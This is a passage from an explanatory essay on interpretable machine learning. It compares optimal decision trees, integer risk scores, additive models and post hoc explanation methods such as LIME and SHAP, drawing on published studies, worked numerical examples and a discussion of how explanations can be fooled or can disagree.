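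The main algorithms differ in what they optimize and how they save time. GOSDT, which Rudin's group published in 2020, adds a penalty of λ for each leaf. MurTree, from 2022, sets a hard limit on the number of splits and uses a specialized, fast routine for trees of depth two. Van der Linden and colleagues used STreeD, from 2023, for their comparisons, on datasets with up to hundreds of thousands of rows. Earlier methods solved the whole problem with general-purpose integer-programming software, which is much slower. *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) adds dynamic programming over left and right subtrees to an integer-programming method.

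### Help from a black box, and giving up the proof

Even with these shortcuts, GOSDT can take a long time on large tables. In 2022 Hayden McTavish, Rudin and others sped it up by using guesses from a black box to find the readable tree that replaces it. They first train an ensemble of trees, such as boosted trees, and note where it divides each numerical feature. If the ensemble divides age only at 21, 26 and 40, the search can ignore all other ages. They also use the ensemble's mistakes to estimate how low the error can go, since a small tree will probably fail on many of the cases that hundreds of trees got wrong. The resulting tree is optimal only if the guesses are good, although there are guarantees on how it compares with the ensemble.

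SPLIT gives up the proof of optimality to run faster. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) observed in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that greedy choices do most of their harm near the top of a tree. Close to the leaves, few people and few further splits remain, so a poor choice has little effect. For trees of depth five, SPLIT therefore tries every combination of splits in the top two levels and completes each one greedily. It keeps the best combination and then replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones.

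A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, looks only one level ahead before finishing greedily, then repeats this in each branch. This is enough for the two drugs, because splitting on the first and then the second separates the patients perfectly. It could still fail if three drugs interacted in the same way, so that a patient reacted after taking an odd number of them, because any first split would leave the greedy algorithm with the original two-drug problem.

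On a dataset of bicycle rentals in Washington, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, LicketySPLIT about one second and GOSDT about 1,000. Babbar and colleagues report negligible losses in accuracy and sparsity, and speeds more than 100 times those of many competing methods. For very small trees SPLIT can be slower than GOSDT, but then both finish in about a second. Rudin is also one of SPLIT's authors, so independent tests would be useful. For most purposes, though, losing the proof seems to matter little, because a lender wants a short and accurate tree and few lenders would pay to know that no other tree is slightly better.

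### How much better than greedy?

Babbar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which optimal trees were on average one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, and up to ten points more accurate on some datasets. Other studies found that optimal trees did worse than CART. Van der Linden and colleagues reviewed these comparisons and concluded that the main reason for the conflict was the depth limit. Optimal trees tend to be more accurate when both kinds have the same limit, but greedy trees grown without a depth limit can catch up by becoming larger.

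Van der Linden and colleagues then compared optimal and greedy trees on 109 real datasets, the largest such comparison at the time. Optimal trees gave a better balance between accuracy and number of leaves, and this advantage grew with more data. At a fixed depth, the greedy tree never recovered the optimal one. Without a depth limit, it matched or exceeded the optimal tree's accuracy but stayed larger. They also tested the long-standing concern that searching harder for the best fit to the training data makes predictions on new data worse. Optimal trees suffered less from this than greedy ones, provided that the analyst tuned their size properly.

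The main benefit of optimization is a smaller tree, with at most a modest gain in accuracy. This helps Rudin's case where readability depends on having few leaves. But the comparison is with other single trees, so it reveals little about the gap in accuracy between optimal trees and boosted trees. Rudin wrote in 2019 that one company's integer-programming software, though sold as optimal, had often done no better than CART in results from 2017. Van der Linden and colleagues note that an integer-programming method published that year didn't reach the optimal tree on larger problems, so some disappointing results may come from searches that never finished.

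*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of readable classifier, including GOSDT and ordinary greedy trees, on 79 datasets. The ranking of the models varied with the dataset, and methods that optimize for sparsity took significantly longer to train. An analyst with a new dataset therefore has good reason to try several kinds of model before spending hours on a tree certified as optimal.

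### What remains out of reach

Most of these algorithms need yes-or-no features. Keeping every possible cut in a column with 500 different values would take 499 yes-or-no columns, so analysts usually group the values into a few bands. A poor choice of bands can make an otherwise exact algorithm miss a pattern. Quant-BnB, from 2022, works directly on numerical columns, but according to Babbar and colleagues it only handles trees up to depth three.

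Finding the best tree of a limited size is also NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In the worst case, an exact search over k features to depth d solves on the order of (2k)^d subproblems. With 100 features and depth five, that is 320 billion, and each further level multiplies it by 200. The shortcuts avoid most of this work on many real datasets, but they are less effective when many features are strongly correlated, because large parts of the search are then harder to rule out.

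Deep optimal trees are still hard to compute. Babbar and colleagues left GOSDT and MurTree out of their tests at depth six because the algorithms took too long. Methods for deeper trees tend to be approximate rather than exact, like the one in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026). Limiting depth doesn't always help readers either. Babbar and colleagues cite a study in which people rated deep trees as more interpretable than shallow ones with the same number of leaves.

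Stopping an exact search early is also risky. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) states that interrupted dynamic programming typically leaves an incomplete or lopsided tree, which can be worse than a greedy one. Stopping CORELS early is less risky because it often finds the best rule list long before it proves that the list is optimal.

Counting errors may be the wrong way to measure a model. Officers found weapons in only about 5% of the New York stops, so a list with no rules that always predicts "no weapon" is about 95% accurate but never identifies a weapon. Angelino and colleagues had to resample the training data to give the rare cases more weight. CORELS also counts false alarms and missed cases equally, and its lists predict yes or no instead of a risk. A hospital that wants to rank patients by their chance of dying needs a model that produces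 probabilities.

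## How scoring systems and additive models are built

A scoring system can provide probabilities if it comes with a table that converts each total into a risk. Rudin gives an example for people leaving prison, which estimates the chance of an arrest within three years. It has five lines:

- at least two prior arrests: 1 point
- a higher number of prior arrests: 1 more point
- prior arrests for breaking a local ordinance: 1 point
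- aged 18 to 24 at release: 1 point
- aged 40 or over at release: −1 point

The risks in her table follow the formula

risk = 1/(1 + e^(1 − score))

where e is about 2.718.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Suppose A, F and G from the table of invented defendants were leaving prison. None of them has a prior arrest, so their scores depend only on age. A is 19 and scores 1, which means a 50% risk of arrest. F is 29 and scores 0 (26.9%), and G is 52 and scores −1 (11.9%). Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by e. Like the three-rule list, the score has sudden jumps, so F's predicted risk would have been nearly twice as high at 24.

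The score looks like something a committee might have written, but an algorithm called RiskSLIM chose both the features and the points from data.

### Why not just round a regression?

The usual way to make a risk score from data is to fit a logistic regression and round its coefficients. A logistic regression adds up a constant and one coefficient for each feature a person has, then converts the total into a risk with 1/(1 + e^(−total)).

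Suppose a model has a constant of −2, four minor features with coefficients of 0.45, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.35, and one major feature with a coefficient of 1.6. Together, the four minor features matter exactly as much as the major one. Rounding turns the minor coefficients into 0 and the major one into 2, so the minor features drop out of the model. A common remedy is to multiply the constant and all the coefficients before rounding, so that the largest coefficient becomes 5. Here the multiplier is 3.125, and rounding then gives coefficients of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5, with a constant of −6.

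| Features the person has | Exact risk | Rounded | Multiplied, then rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Four minor ones | 40.1% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Major one only | 40.1% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| All five | 76.9% | 50.0% | 95.3% |

Multiplying first keeps all the features and ranks people sensibly, but the totals are about three times too large, so the predicted risks are too extreme.

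Both problems occur with real data. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) compared ways of building scores with at most five features. On records of 22,530 people released from prison, ordinary rounding left a single feature and an AUC of 0.555, barely better than guessing. Multiplying before rounding raised the AUC to 0.692, but the predicted risks differed from the observed ones by 24 percentage points on average. RiskSLIM reached an AUC of 0.699 with an average difference of 2.4 points.

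Burgess's old method of one point per feature ranked these people nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.698, but its predicted risks were off by 22 percentage points. On some other datasets, it ranked people noticeably worse than RiskSLIM. Crude points may therefore be enough for ranking people by risk, but not for estimating how risky they are.

### What RiskSLIM minimizes

RiskSLIM looks for the score that minimizes

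(average logistic loss) + C × (number of features with non-zero points)

where all points must be whole numbers, usually from −5 to 5. The logistic loss for one person is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a model gives someone an 88.1% risk of arrest, the loss is 0.13 if the arrest happens and 2.13 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are expensive. The constant C is the price of a feature, just as λ is the price of a rule in CORELS.

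SLIM, an earlier method from 2013, also chooses whole-number points, but like CORELS it minimizes the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions. Its point totals don't translate into risks, and it may rank people badly even when its yes-or-no predictions are good.

Analysts can add their own conditions to RiskSLIM, such as allowing at most three age thresholds or requiring that any score that uses sex also use hypertension. If the best score then fits badly, a proof of optimality shows that the conditions are too strict. Ustun and Rudin used this approach when they built a score for seizures in intensive care.

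### Cutting planes, step by step

With 48 features, there are about 170 billion ways to assign points to exactly five of them, and calculating the loss of each would require a pass through all the data. RiskSLIM avoids most of this work by using an approximation of the loss that is quick to compute.

The loss, plotted against the points, forms a bowl. A cutting plane is a flat surface that touches this bowl at one place and lies below it everywhere else. Computing one takes a single pass through the data. Several planes approximate the bowl from below, and a computer can search this approximation for the best whole numbers without using the data again.

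For a score with a single feature, the planes are straight lines. Suppose giving the feature b points produces an average loss of 0.5 + 0.1(b − 1.4)², and ignore the penalty for using the feature. The search starts with lines that touch this curve at b = 0 and b = 5.

| Round | Lines touch the curve at | Most promising whole number | Loss must be at least | Actual loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
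| 1 | 0, 5 | 2 | 0.136 | 0.536 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 5 | 1 | 0.416 | 0.516 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 5 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.516 |

In the first round, the lines allow a loss as low as 0.136 at b = 2. The actual loss there is 0.536, so the algorithm adds a line that touches the curve at b = 2 and searches again. By the third round, the lower bound equals the actual loss at b = 1, which proves that no other whole number gives a lower loss.

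But finding the best whole numbers for the approximation gets harder with every plane. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 rows and 20 features, the simple procedure stalled in round 86 and still had a poor score after six hours. Ustun and Rudin allow fractions at first, because that problem is easy. If a feature gets 1.4 points, the algorithm splits the problem in two, with at most 1 point for that feature in one branch and at least 2 in the other. It adds a plane only when an answer contains only whole numbers, and drops any branch whose lower bound is no better than the best score so far. On the same dataset, this version came within 10% of the optimum in nine minutes and found the best score in just under four hours.

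Ustun and Rudin then ran RiskSLIM for 20 minutes on each of six real datasets, with a limit of five features. It had the highest AUC, or tied for it, on five datasets, but it proved optimality on only two. They describe the other four results as close to optimal. That seems generous for the spam filter, because the lowest possible loss could still have been up to 28% below the loss RiskSLIM reached.

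They also fitted 1,100 logistic regressions to each dataset, rounded the coefficients, and then changed one feature's points at a time until this no longer reduced the loss. The best scoring system from each pool had an AUC at most 0.023 below RiskSLIM's, and it tied on two datasets. As with decision trees, a good search gets most of the benefit without a proof of optimality.

### FasterRisk

In *FasterRisk*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), who include Rudin, give up the proof of optimality altogether. Their algorithm has three steps.

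1. It chooses the features by *beam search*, with fractional coefficients. It keeps the ten best models with one feature, tries adding every other feature to each, keeps the ten best models with two features, and continues to the chosen size. A greedy search would keep only one model at each stage.
2. It swaps single features in the best model for others and keeps the versions whose loss is at most 30% higher. This gives the user a pool of different models.
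3. It multiplies each model's coefficients by 20 different numbers before rounding. It rounds one coefficient at a time, up or down, so as to compensate for the ones it has already rounded, and keeps the multiplier that gives the lowest loss.

FasterRisk divides a total by the multiplier before converting it into a risk. In the rounding example, dividing the totals by 3.125 fixes the extreme risks, giving risks of 12.8%, 34.5%, 42.1% and 72.3%, all within six percentage points of the exact ones. The user never sees the division, because it only changes the table of risks printed under the score.

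Liu and colleagues report that FasterRisk finishes within minutes. RiskSLIM did not finish within 15 minutes on scores with more than four features for census incomes, more than two for COMPAS data and more than one for a set of loan applications. FasterRisk also had the highest AUC on all six datasets they show, even when RiskSLIM had an hour. Although FasterRisk does not prove that its scores are optimal, it can beat RiskSLIM because it searches a much larger set of scores, while RiskSLIM looks for the best score without a multiplier.

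The pool of models can matter to individual patients. FasterRisk produced the two scores below from the same data to estimate the risk that a breast lesion is malignant.

| | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Oval shape | −2 | not used |
| Circumscribed (well-defined) margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 | 2 |
| Aged 45 or over | not used | 1 |
| Aged 60 or over | 3 | 3 |
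| AUC on held-out cases | 0.853 | 0.859 |

A 62-year-old woman has an oval lesion whose margin is neither circumscribed nor spiculated. Score 1 gives her 1 point, a risk of 42.4%, and Score 2 gives her 4 points, a risk of 57.9%. The two scores are about equally good at ranking patients, but they put her risk on opposite sides of 50%. A doctor can at least see that the difference comes from the lines for oval shape and for being 45 or over, and decide which score makes more medical sense.

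### From points to curves

The score for released prisoners is already a simple additive model. Its curve for age has three steps, at 1 point up to 24, 0 points from 25 to 39 and −1 point from 40. If the heights needn't be whole numbers and the curve can have as many steps as the data support, the result is a full additive model:

log-odds = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

The log-odds are the total that goes into the risk formula, and f₁₂ is an optional term for two features together. When the outcome is a quantity, such as the number of bicycles rented in an hour, the sum is the prediction.

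An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds the curves out of small decision trees. It works like boosted trees, except that each tree uses only one feature and training cycles through the features. All curves start flat, and the model gives everyone a risk of 43% because three of the seven invented defendants were arrested. Its error is +0.57 for each person who was arrested and −0.43 for each person who wasn't.

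The first tree uses only age. Suppose it splits at 25. The average error is +0.24 for the three younger defendants and −0.18 for the four older ones, so the algorithm might add a tenth of these amounts to the age curve, raising it by 0.024 below 25 and lowering it by 0.018 above. Then it recalculates everyone's error and fits a tree that uses only prior arrests, then one for the next feature. After the last feature it returns to age, and it repeats this cycle for many rounds. The steps are small because the first feature would otherwise absorb any effect that it shares with later ones.

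Training an EBM is much quicker than searching for the best whole-number score. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports a median training time of four seconds on a laptop across 24 datasets.

Sometimes the effect of one feature depends on another. Bicycle rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days, but have one broad peak around midday on days off. A single curve for the hour averages the two patterns, so EBMs usually add terms for pairs of features. Once the single curves are fitted, a method called FAST estimates how much each pair would reduce the remaining error, and the EBM adds terms for the pairs that would reduce it most. Each pair term is a heatmap with one feature on each axis.

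In *BAM*, Koike (2026) found that adding pairwise terms to an EBM cut its typical error on hourly bicycle rentals from 100 to 49, compared with 41 for boosted trees. On a diabetes dataset, they only raised the AUC from 0.829 to 0.831. An analyst can train the model with and without these terms to see whether the gain in accuracy justifies the extra heatmaps.

### Reading and editing a curve

A curve's height at a person's value is how much that feature adds to their log-odds, compared with the average person. If the age curve is 0.69 higher at 22 than at 35, being 22 rather than 35 doubles the odds, since e^0.69 is about 2. A reader can reproduce a prediction by looking up the height on each curve and the cell on each heatmap for the person's values, then adding them to the constant.

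Editing is simple too, because a computer can store a curve as a list of heights, one for each narrow range of values. For example, a model of loan defaults might have an age curve that dips sharply between 80 and 82 because the data include only three borrowers of that age, all of whom repaid. The lender can replace the dip with the average of the heights on either side, which changes predictions only for borrowers aged 80 to 82. But some of the dip's effect will remain if age also appears in a heatmap, or if the model has partly attributed those three repayments to a related feature such as retirement. The lender should retest the model after editing it.

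An additive model with fifty curves is less readable than a five-line score. A judge can add five numbers in her head and see every factor in the score at a glance. She could look at fifty curves one by one, but she would need a computer to combine them and would probably forget the first few before reaching the last. Heatmaps make this worse, since the default setting in Koike's tests allows five pairs per feature, or up to 65 heatmaps for the 13 features in the bicycle data. Calling both kinds of model interpretable is a little misleading, because accuracy figures for one are often used to defend the other.

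Koike adds that the heatmaps are often so irregular that nobody can check them against what experts know. His alternative uses a few terms, each restricted to a single smooth hill or valley over two features. With 15 terms, its typical error on the bicycle data was 66, between those of the EBMs with and without pairs. On census incomes its AUC was 0.912, compared with 0.929 for an EBM with pairs, so the simpler shapes do reduce accuracy somewhat. Koike didn't test whether people understand them better.

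### Choosing pairs and splitting curves with a black box

Two other methods from 2026 use a black box to decide what the readable model should contain. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) start with TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. This neural network is pretrained on many tables and can predict on a new one without being trained for it. They apply a post hoc explanation method that hides different sets of features and records how TabPFN's predictions change. They then add the combinations of features that matter most often to an EBM as extra terms.

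They ranked nine ways of choosing the terms on 79 datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. Their method had an average rank of 3.5 on regression tasks and 3.1 on classification, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for FAST. Ranks don't measure how much accuracy improved, and datasets with so few features have at most 36 pairs to choose from. The method can also select combinations of three features, which don't fit on a single heatmap.

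Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations is much weaker here. If the explanation of TabPFN is wrong, the EBM may include a useless term or miss a good one, but it still learns the shape of each term from the data, and anyone can see the result.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* replaces heatmaps with *conditional effects*, separate curves for the same feature under different conditions. In a model that predicts rentals, for example, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the working-day curve adds 246 rentals to the prediction, while the day-off curve subtracts 122. To find the conditions, the method trains boosted trees and searches for splits that make each feature's effect more uniform within each group. It keeps the most useful splits and fits the curves to the data.

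On 24 datasets, this method never did worse than an EBM without pairs. Compared with an EBM with pairs, it did worse on eleven and better on one, but it needed only about eight extra curves, while the EBM used about 15 heatmaps. The curves can be harder to read because one feature's curve can depend on another feature. For example, the effect of temperature differs before and after about 6:30 am, so a reader who changes the hour from 6 to 7 has to remember that the temperature curve changes too. A dotted line on the chart marks where this happens.

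The paper also includes a small test of how well people read these models. Twenty-five participants, about half of whom rated themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, answered questions about how the predicted number of rentals changes with the hour. They got only 54% right with the conditional curves and 34% with the heatmaps. The order of the two formats was not balanced, so practice may explain some of the difference.

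## The case for keeping the black box and explaining it

Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models all limit what a model can learn so that people can read it. Many researchers and practitioners would rather train whichever model predicts best, then explain to each person who deals with it what that person needs to know. The explanation doesn't have to cover the whole calculation. For example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision, and the engineer who built the model wants to know whether it relies on a feature it shouldn't.

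*Explainable machine learning for public policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023) draws on more than 100 projects with governments and nonprofits to describe five uses for explanations. Its running example is a system that ranks police officers by their risk of an incident such as unjustified force, so that the department can offer training or counselling. Developers use explanations to find mistakes, such as a model that relies on a code officials enter only after investigating an incident. Senior officers use them to decide whether to adopt the system. Internal affairs staff use them to judge whether a particular warning is plausible and to decide how to respond. If the explanation points to months of high-stress dispatches, staff can give the officer quieter duties. The officer can use the explanation to dispute an error in the record or try to lower the risk.

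Amarasinghe and colleagues add that public agencies often combine jail bookings, ambulance dispatches and case files over several time periods, and that condensing these data into a handful of meaningful features can be especially hard. Post hoc methods explain a model without changing it, so they don't reduce its accuracy. But Amarasinghe and colleagues call faithfulness to the model a key challenge, and complain that researchers mostly test these methods on benchmark problems or with paid online participants, who don't have to make high-stakes decisions.

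### LIME

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It explains one prediction at a time:

1. Make many copies of the person's record and randomly alter the features in each.
2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a small linear model to the black box's predictions on the weighted copies.

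The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. A person judges the black box as a whole by reading the explanations for a varied selection of cases.

Suppose a black box predicts risks of 20%, 40%, 42%, 43% and 44% for otherwise identical people with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 prior arrests. To explain the prediction for someone with two, LIME fits a line to the predictions for altered copies of that person. If it uses only copies with one to three prior arrests, the line rises by 1.5 percentage points per arrest. If it uses all five and weights them equally, the line rises by 5.1 points. Both lines describe the same black box over different ranges, and someone has to choose the range.

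Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin report that non-experts using LIME's explanations could pick which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. The non-experts also greatly improved a poor text classifier by changing its features. These results support using LIME to find faults, which is less demanding than telling a defendant why a score is high.

### SHAP

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They thought the growth of big data had made complex models more valuable and therefore the conflict between accuracy and interpretability more pressing. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are features, and the payoff is the difference between one person's predicted risk and the average prediction.

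Take an invented black box with two features and a 19-year-old who has no job.

| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Aged 19 | 50% |
| No job | 35% |
| Both | 70% |

If age comes first, it adds 20 points, and having no job then adds another 20. If the job comes first, it adds 5 points and age adds 35. SHAP averages over the two orders:

age: (20 + 35)/2 = 27.5 points

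no job: (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5 points

Together they add up to 40 percentage points, exactly the gap between 30% and 70%. Three features can be ordered in six ways, but ten can be ordered in about 3.6 million, so software usually estimates the averages or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof assumes a fixed table like the one above and doesn't specify how to fill it in. Entries such as the prediction for "no job" alone can't be read directly from the model, because it needs an age too.

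SHAP can fill in ages from the whole population or only from people without jobs. For example, the black box that uses only age might give everyone under 25 a risk of 60% and everyone else 20%, in a population where half of all people, but 90% of those without jobs, are under 25. With ages from the whole population, SHAP gives a young person without a job 20 points for age and none for employment. With ages from people without jobs, knowing only that the person has no job raises the average prediction from 40% to 56%, so SHAP gives 12 points to age and 8 to employment, even though the model never uses employment. The first method is clearly better for someone who wants to know what the model computes, but it requires running the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a 19-year-old with a pension.

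### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, want explanations to help the people affected understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000, who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Conveying how millions of interacting variables produced the refusal would be extremely hard, and companies don't want to reveal trade secrets or help people game the system. A counterfactual explanation like this one avoids both problems.

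Ideally, a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the result, with everything else held constant. But Wachter and colleagues often prefer to offer several possible changes, because an applicant may be unable to make the smallest one. They adapt the idea from philosophers' work on knowledge, where one test of whether somebody knows a fact is to ask if they would stop believing it were it false. A counterfactual similarly describes what the model's output depends on, whether or not the model is right about the world.

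Leonelli (2026) objects in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation produced by a separate system, not the model itself. That objection doesn't apply to a counterfactual explanation, which reports the model's own output.

Even so, a true counterfactual can be bad advice. An applicant told that she would have been approved with an income of £45,000 may change employer to earn it, only for her score to fall because she has just started a job. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating changes in income and career together, which helps if the lender can guess which changes go together. Counterfactuals are also better for contesting facts than for contesting reasoning. If the lender recorded her income as £30,000 by mistake, the applicant can see that the error mattered, but she can't tell from the £45,000 counterfactual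 whether £35,000 would have been enough in another neighbourhood.

### Hiding a racist model

LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered records, and many of these don't resemble real people. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest owner could exploit this. The paper's model checks whether a record looks real. If it does, the model discriminates. If the record looks like one that LIME or SHAP has altered, the model uses a harmless feature instead, so the explanation attributes the decision to that feature.

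The check was a random forest trained to tell real records from altered ones. On the COMPAS data, with 6,172 defendants, the discriminatory part predicted high risk for every African American defendant and nobody else. It also used race on data about crime in US communities, and it used sex on German credit data. The table gives the share of held-out cases in which the explanation shifted from race or sex to a single harmless feature.

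| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Crime in US communities | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% |

When Slack and colleagues used two harmless features to disguise discriminatory models, they removed race from the top of SHAP's ranking in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of the communities. They put this down to the rule that SHAP's attributions must add up to the prediction, which tends to spread them over several features. The models designed to fool SHAP also agreed with the original discriminatory models on only 75% to 91% of held-out cases, whereas those designed to fool LIME agreed on all of them.

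A regulator could detect this model's bias without any explanation method by running it on real defendants and counting the high-risk predictions by race. The attack is still a good reason not to accept a clean SHAP chart as proof that a model is fair. The same weakness affects explanations of models that weren't designed to deceive. Those models weren't trained on 19-year-olds with pensions, so their predictions for such people may be nonsense, but the explanation still uses those predictions.

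*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this particular attack. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) gives guarantees about attributions under attack for models that combine predictions from many small random subsets of the features. Such a model already works with partial records, so hiding features from it is less artificial. But the guarantees don't extend to other kinds of model, so a regulator couldn't rely on them for every black box a lender might submit.

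### Explanations that disagree

Data scientists often apply several explanation methods to the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

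Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, using several measures of agreement. Suppose one method ranks age, prior arrests and employment as the top three features, and another ranks prior arrests, age and sex. A measure that counts shared features gives 0.67, but a stricter one that also requires them to be in the same position gives 0. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on credit data with twenty features.

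Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. In the example with prior arrests, going from two to three raises the risk by only one point, but someone with two has a much higher risk than someone with none. A method that measures the effect of small changes will rank prior arrests low, while one that compares the person with the average defendant may rank them high. This difference is a problem because both methods produce a list called "most important features", and 18 of the 25 data scientists paid close attention to the order of such a list.

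*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as one signal alongside other checks, and proposes training the black box so that different explanation methods agree more. This would reduce some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. This training also restricts the model for the sake of its explanations, which defenders of black boxes had hoped to avoid.

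### What an attribution doesn't tell you

If an explanation attributes 20 points of someone's risk to debt, it doesn't follow that paying some of the debt off would help, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves. Someone who reads that explanation will probably conclude that it would.

Even in a model with one feature, a SHAP attribution doesn't show whether changing that feature would raise or lower the prediction. Suppose two models use only debt, and both give an applicant who owes $10,000 a risk of 50%, compared with an average of 30%. SHAP's attributions have to add up to the difference, so debt gets 20 percentage points in both models. But if the applicant paid off $1,000, her risk would fall to 45% under the first model and rise to 55% under the second. An attribution of zero may mean only that her prediction equals the average,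 even if a small change in her debt would alter it sharply.

The theorem covers SHAP and every other method whose attributions add up to the difference from a baseline and which treats the features of an additive model separately. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as with ordinary neural networks, no way of reading these attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model responds to a change in a feature. Linear models are an exception. A guarantee has to hold in the worst case, so the theorem alone doesn't show that SHAP often misleads people, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that some entry criteria had no effect on survival.

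Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, a lender can test whether paying off debt lowers the predicted risk by reducing the debt in the record and rerunning the model. Their work undermines a common use of SHAP but gives defenders of black boxes a good alternative, which is close to a counterfactual. This method requires access to the model, which the owner of a secret model may not grant.

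Closely correlated features cause another problem. Suppose a dataset contains both age and years since leaving school. Boosted trees may rely mostly on age, but mostly on years since leaving school after retraining with a different random seed. Each SHAP ranking can be right about its own model and still contradict the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that with such features no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and offers a relaxed standard. An explainer could, for instance, report the two features as tied, but the ranking would then be incomplete. Interpretable models are also subject to this instability, because a small decision tree might swap one feature for the other when retrained.

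### Turning explanations into predictors

In September 2026, Jacob Selbæk and Hugo Hammer tried to measure how much explanations convey about a black box in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They reason that anyone who has a good account of what a model does with each feature should be able to reproduce its predictions using that account alone.

For SHAP, they collect the attributions for many people and plot them against the value of each feature. They divide each feature's values into up to 20 ranges and average the points in each range to get one curve per feature. To predict for a new person, they add up the heights of the curves at that person's feature values. They fit only a constant, so the score reflects the explanation rather than an algorithm that makes up for its gaps. When they scrambled the curves, the predictions became worse than always guessing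 the average, which suggests that the test measures what the explanations contain.

The evaluation covered 13 real datasets and four kinds of black box. The predictor from SHAP reproduced 80% of the variation in the black box's predictions, and the one from LIME reproduced 54%. LIME's curves had roughly the right shape but were too flat. Rescaling each curve raised LIME to 76% and SHAP to only 82%. How missing features were filled in, which matters so much in the age and employment example, made almost no difference to SHAP's score for the tree-based models.

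Selbæk and Hammer also tested how well each predictor ranked the real outcomes. Only eight of the datasets have yes-or-no outcomes, so the AUCs must come from those.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Predictor built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Predictor built from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's position, though they don't claim to settle the debate. The SHAP curves carry nearly as much information about the outcome as the additive model. Keeping the black box and explaining it therefore preserves the extra accuracy and, in their view, loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown.

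But these explanations leave out what makes the black box more accurate, which is the reason to keep it. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap between 0.900 and 0.917 to interactions between features, which a sum of single-feature curves can't show. When a patient's prediction depends on an unusual combination of symptoms, the black box may be right where the additive model is wrong, and the curves won't show why. Anyone content with curves could instead use the additive model, which scored slightly higher than the SHAP predictor and calculates its predictions directly from its curves.

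The design also averages over people, so it tests the general pattern, not the explanation any one person receives. In the two-feature example, having no job is worth 12.5 points for a 19-year-old but might be worth 3 for a 50-year-old, and the averaged curve would give both the same number. The test doesn't involve human readers either. Selbæk and Hammer say an explanation that scattered its information over forty features would score well but be useless in practice.

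Unlike a typical EBM, the additive model in the comparison had no terms for pairs of features. Adding them might recover some of the missing 0.017, but the study didn't test this.

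## The case for judging a model by its tested results

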